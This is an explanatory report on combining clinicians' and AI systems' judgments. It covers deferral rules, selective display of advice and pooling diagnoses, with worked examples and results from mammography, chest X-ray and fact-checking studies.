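Giving people accurate figures may not change how they use advice either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 377 people judged whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. They stated a probability, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their estimate. About half received the AI's accuracy and error rates beforehand, and the rest received no information about it. Both groups revised in the same pattern. They barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed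 with a confident belief, and changed them most when it contradicted one.

This pattern doesn't fit the kind of equation that Agarwal and colleagues used for radiologists. Kovach and colleagues got better predictions from a rule in which people ignore the AI if they already agree with it and otherwise move part of the way towards its answer. If radiologists do the same, the low weight they seemed to give the AI may partly come from averaging cases where they agreed with it and ignored it with cases where they disagreed and responded. In that case, telling them to give the AI more weight in general would be poor advice.

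### Showing what the AI adds

Amin and colleagues attribute much of the harm from AI advice to the doctor and the AI relying on the same evidence. A judgment the doctor makes before seeing the AI's output is independent of that output, but it still depends on the image they both use. Showing the AI's confidence doesn't reveal this overlap.

One kind of explanation does address the overlap. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an AI's output as how much an ideal Bayesian decision-maker who already knew people's own decisions would gain from seeing it. Amin and colleagues use a similar definition. The value is zero if the AI only repeats what people's decisions already reflect. Researchers can estimate the value from past cases with known outcomes.

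They then adapted SHAP, a common method that shows how much each feature of a case contributed to an AI's prediction. Their version shows how much each feature contributed to what the AI adds to human judgment. On an X-ray, ordinary SHAP might highlight the obvious shadow that every radiologist notices, while their version should give more prominence to what radiologists tend to miss.

In an experiment, online workers made fewer errors with this explanation added to ordinary SHAP than they did unaided, which is evidence of augmentation. The reduction was larger than with ordinary SHAP alone or with no explanation. Guo and colleagues applied their framework to chest X-rays only as a demonstration, so its effect on radiologists is unknown. The method also relies on the decisions people usually make, so it can't account for what a particular radiologist has noticed in a particular patient.

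A display could get closer to that by using the radiologist's first judgment. In the earlier example, she estimated a 30% chance of a finding and the AI estimated 40%, and the correct combined estimate depended on how much their evidence overlapped. The software could show how often the finding was present in past patients with a similar pair of estimates. This would require many cases with recorded first judgments and reliable outcomes. The software would then do most of the combining, though the radiologist could still overrule a figure that already included her opinion.

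## Tests of dividing cases or pooling answers by rule

Even with better displays and training, clinicians still have to judge, case by case, how far to trust the AI. A hospital can replace that judgment with a rule that assigns each case to either the clinician or the AI, or it can have both answer every case separately and combine their answers with a formula.

### Learning to defer

The simplest way to divide cases is to send the clinician every case on which the AI is unsure, but she may do even worse on those cases than the AI. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag developed further in 2020, takes her record into account.

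Developers collect past cases with the AI's output, the clinician's own decision and the true diagnosis. They use these to train a rule that predicts whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right on a new case and assigns the case accordingly. They can also train the AI and the rule together, so that the AI specialises in cases that clinicians find hard.

Suppose an AI is confident on 700 of 1,000 cases and unsure about the other 300.

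| | Correct on the 700 confident cases | Correct on the 300 uncertain cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 665 (95%) | 186 (62%) | 851 |
| Clinician alone | 588 (84%) | 213 (71%) | 801 |
| AI takes the 700, clinician takes the 300 | 665 | 213 | 878 |

Dividing the cases gets 87.8% right, compared with 85.1% for the AI alone and 80.1% for the clinician alone. The clinician is less accurate than the AI overall, and she finds the AI's 300 uncertain cases harder than the rest. The division still achieves complementarity because she is more accurate than the AI on those 300 cases, which is the condition Donahue and colleagues identified.

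If she were right on only 55% of the uncertain cases, sending them to her would give a total of 830, which is worse than using the AI alone. A rule trained on her past decisions would then assign every case to the AI.

The drawback of deferral is that each case gets only one opinion. The clinician may know something about one of the 700 patients that would have let her correct the AI, but she never sees that case.

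### Simulations with past cases

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral with mammograms from the German screening programme. Their AI cleared the mammograms it rated confidently normal and flagged those it rated confidently suspicious. The simulation deferred the rest to radiologists, using the decisions they had made without AI at the time of screening.

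The researchers chose the two thresholds on one set of mammograms and tested them on others. The table shows the results for 82,851 mammograms from two sites that had supplied no training data for the AI.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Cases divided between them | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The division beat both members on both measures, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms. The division worked because the AI was much better on the mammograms it kept (an AUC of 0.982) than on the whole set (0.951). If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the division would flag about one more cancer for every 6,400 women than one radiologist would, and about 10 fewer healthy women per 1,000. These figures count individual readers' flags, before any consensus meeting.

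The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the AI got no credit for any cancer that both original readers had missed. The simulation also cannot show how the division would affect interval cancers.

Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI classification. Their simulation therefore estimates what would happen if the AI made those decisions itself, which may be quite different from what happens when it advises a radiologist. In the PRAIM study, radiologists kept their original decision after about half of the alerts that questioned a clear result. Vara, which makes the software used in PRAIM, funded the simulation study and employed several of its researchers.

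CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, learns a similar rule from an existing AI's confidence scores, clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses, so a hospital doesn't have to retrain the AI. In a simulation with past UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These simulations, too, reused decisions from clinicians who did not know that a rule would later divide their cases.

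### Why few cases should go to a radiologist with AI

A hospital could also send some cases to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray experiment to work out which cases should go to the AI alone, to an unaided radiologist, or to a radiologist with AI. Their rule assigns each case based only on the probability the AI gives.

They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 with or without the AI, that the AI's reading is free, and that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding. They then varied the cost of a missed finding. At $100, paying for a radiologist is worthwhile only if she prevents the equivalent of at least one missed finding in every 10 patients. At $10,000, she needs to prevent the equivalent of only one in every 1,000.

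For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. That figure seems far too low for a finding that could be pneumonia or cancer. When the cost is high enough, radiologists should decide 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's output.

Few cases go to radiologists working with AI because the advice helped them mainly when the AI gave a probability below 20%, and on those X-rays the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists using its advice. The advice didn't save them any time on those X-rays either. When the probability was in the middle of the range, radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its output made them perform worse.

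If radiologists were ideal Bayesians, they would read many more cases with the AI once a missed finding cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only agree with it. The argument for having radiologists and AI work separately therefore depends on how radiologists currently use the AI's advice, and training that corrected their mistakes would weaken that argument.

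The division with the least harm from errors would also save about $4.90 of the $10 per patient. But the analysis covers one finding at a time. If the AI can safely rule out an opacity but a radiologist must check the heart, the hospital still has to pay for a reading. The savings are more realistic when the X-ray is ordered to check for only one finding.

### Choosing when to show the advice

Under selective disclosure, the clinician decides every case but sees the AI's output only when it is likely to help. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn when to show it. The method estimates how often people would be wrong on a given kind of case with and without the advice. If doctors are wrong on 20% of such cases without the advice and 12% with it, showing it lowers the error rate by 8 percentage points. If the figures are 10% and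 14%, the software should hide it.

The best policy is to show the advice where this value is highest, and never where it is negative. A learned rule has to estimate the value, so it can still do worse than never showing the advice. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can do.

They tested the method on synthetic data, emails that might be fraudulent, and the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' study. Selective disclosure did better than always or never showing the advice. In two experiments with people, the learned rule did at least as well as letting participants choose when to see the advice, but its advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people seem to follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

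Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), two of whom are economists who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, tested both dividing cases and hiding advice in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web to check. The AI, GPT-4o, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true, without access to the web.

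In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability for every statement. When it was between 33% and 69%, they did better than the AI alone would have. For example, at 50% they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy the AI. The economists used these results to design several policies and predict their accuracy, then tested the policies on 2,000 new people.

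| Policy | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and always see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability helped them do better than they did alone, but they still did worse than the AI alone, as in many clinical experiments. Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced better results than either achieved alone. When the AI handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The best formula for combining each participant's estimate with the AI's would have reached about 75.3%,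 so dividing the statements captured nearly all of the possible gain.

The experiment found no reason to hide the AI's probability from someone who had to decide, whereas radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions. Overlapping evidence may explain the difference. In the experiment, participants' estimates were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so treating the AI as an independent source was nearly correct. Radiologists and image-reading software look at the same X-ray, so treating the software as independent may be a larger error.

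The advice did make people work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This hardly reduced their accuracy, but a radiologist who spent 40% less time searching might miss something that the AI was not designed to find.

### Pooling independent diagnoses

Deferral uses one opinion per case, while pooling combines all of them and can help even when no one knows in advance who is better on which cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled diagnoses from doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases. The doctors had given 40,762 answers on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on cases. The five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses.

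Doctors and models describe the same disease in different words, so software first matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then received 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy. They estimated the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had answered only a few cases.

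For example, suppose that a doctor and two models have equal weights.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Blood clot in the lung | Pneumonia |
| Model A | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lung |
| Model B | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung |

The blood clot gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1.5 and heart failure gets 1. The pooled list therefore puts the clot first, although both models ranked something else higher.

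Pooling one doctor's answer with one model's did better than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. The gain was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest. Adding a doctor also improved the pooled answers of all five models.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different mistakes. Individual doctors left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and individual models did so in 34% to 54%. Doctors listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed, and models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases that a doctor missed. These figures imply that the right diagnosis was on a doctor's list, the best model's list or both in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for that model's list alone.

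Some of the models' lead over individual doctors comes from the format, since doctors could enter just one diagnosis while the models always gave five. Five doctors together had the right diagnosis on their list in 78% of cases, more often than any single model.

Pooling models with each other can also improve diagnostic accuracy. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), three models together had the right diagnosis among their top five in 75.3% of cases, while single models averaged 59.0%. This compares the group with the average model, not the best one. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong, so a doctor can catch errors that another model may repeat.

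Pooling suits this task particularly well because SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong diagnoses will often differ, while two correct ones will match. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer, always match, so pooling may help less there.

The doctors in the earlier vignette trials usually failed to beat the AI they were using, partly because they rejected its good suggestions. Pooling the answers by formula avoids this problem when the formula's result is final. But if a hospital shows the pooled list to a doctor who makes the final decision, the doctor can still reject it. Zöller and colleagues did not test how doctors would use the list.

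They also warn that the gain is probably an upper limit for real practice, because the platform's editors choose cases partly for their educational value and may leave out common, straightforward ones. The models tested are also old. The newer GPT-5 outscored unaided doctors by 40 points in the kidney trial, and one doctor's opinion may add little to a model that far ahead.

### Changes in clinicians' behaviour

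Amin and colleagues point out that work on learning to defer treats people's decisions as fixed. But a clinician who knows why an AI sent her a case has good reason to judge it differently. If an AI removed 630 healthy women out of 1,000, as in Leibig and colleagues' simulation, the cancer rate among the rest would rise from 6 to about 16 per 1,000. That higher rate would justify recalling women more readily, but a radiologist might adjust too little or too much.

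Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how large this effect could be. They considered a rule under which the AI accepts statements it rates as more than 58% likely to be true, and people judge the rest without seeing its rating. If people judged those remaining statements as they had before, they would get 61.2% of them right. If they took into account that the remaining statements were more often false, their predicted accuracy would be 65.3%.

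The experiment didn't test that policy. But when the AI took all the statements it was confident about and participants learned what share of the others was true, overall accuracy was 74.7%, close to the predicted 74.8%. This suggests a hospital should tell clinicians how common the disease is among the cases they receive. In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's score for each mammogram, and false alarms barely rose.

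If a rule sends clinicians only difficult cases, they could tire faster or lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like. A short online experiment can't detect either effect, so a hospital would have to keep measuring their performance after introducing the rule.

### Rules that go out of date

A rule that divides cases well can become worse than using the AI alone if the AI improves. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose a software update raises the AI's accuracy on the 300 uncertain cases from 62% to 75%. The AI alone would now get 890 right, but the old rule would still send those 300 cases to the clinician, and the team would get 878 right.

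Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated how their policy would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, the new model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send people only 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5%, and its advantage over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every case with the new model's advice, they would be right on 83.0% of statements, 3.4 points below the model alone. The new model's true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of 20 apparent errors that the economists checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

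They could make this calculation without a new experiment on people, using only the new model's probabilities for statements with known answers, because they assumed that someone who sees a probability of 60% does equally well whichever model produced it. A hospital could update its rule the same way if this were true of clinicians. But the assumption usually fails when people and the AI share evidence, so a radiology department would probably need new readings from its own radiologists.

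### The cost of joint data

Rules for dividing cases need records of how the clinician and the AI each performed on the same kinds of patient. Such records also make it possible to avoid the limit set by the no-free-lunch theorem. In the example, the clinician is right on 71% of the uncertain cases and the AI on 62%. A rough calculation suggests that a hospital would need about 210 uncertain cases, or 700 cases in all, to reduce the margin of error to those nine percentage points. To compare sensitivities that precisely in screening, it would need 210 cancers, which would mean screening about 35,000 women.

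Selective disclosure requires more data, because someone has to judge each case without the advice and someone else with it. Giacchetta and colleagues' method also learns a rule for the average person. A rule for one radiologist would need many more of her readings.

Screening programmes that haven't yet adopted AI already have much of this information. Leibig and colleagues needed no new readings, because German sites had recorded each radiologist's independent decision for years. Once every radiologist sees the AI's output, a programme stops collecting unaided decisions. A programme that might want to divide cases later should save its unaided decisions before it switches the software on, and keep collecting some afterwards.

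### Responsibility for cases no clinician reads

When only an AI reads a mammogram and clears it, no radiologist can reasonably answer for a missed cancer. The hospital chose the threshold and the manufacturer built the software, so the two would have to agree in advance who investigates mistakes and who compensates patients. Unless the law settles this, a hospital may prefer a less accurate arrangement in which a clinician signs every report.

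Leibig and colleagues designed their system for an individual reader before the consensus meeting. A programme with double reading could therefore compromise by using it for one reader while the other still read every mammogram. This would save less work, but a human would see every woman's images. If both readers used the same AI to clear mammograms, no human would see the ones it cleared.

A hospital could also have clinicians read a random sample of the cases that the AI decides, without seeing its answers. If they read 1 in 20 of these cases, the AI would still save them 95% of the work. Their readings would help the hospital find mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, and would show when clinicians had become better than the AI at these cases.
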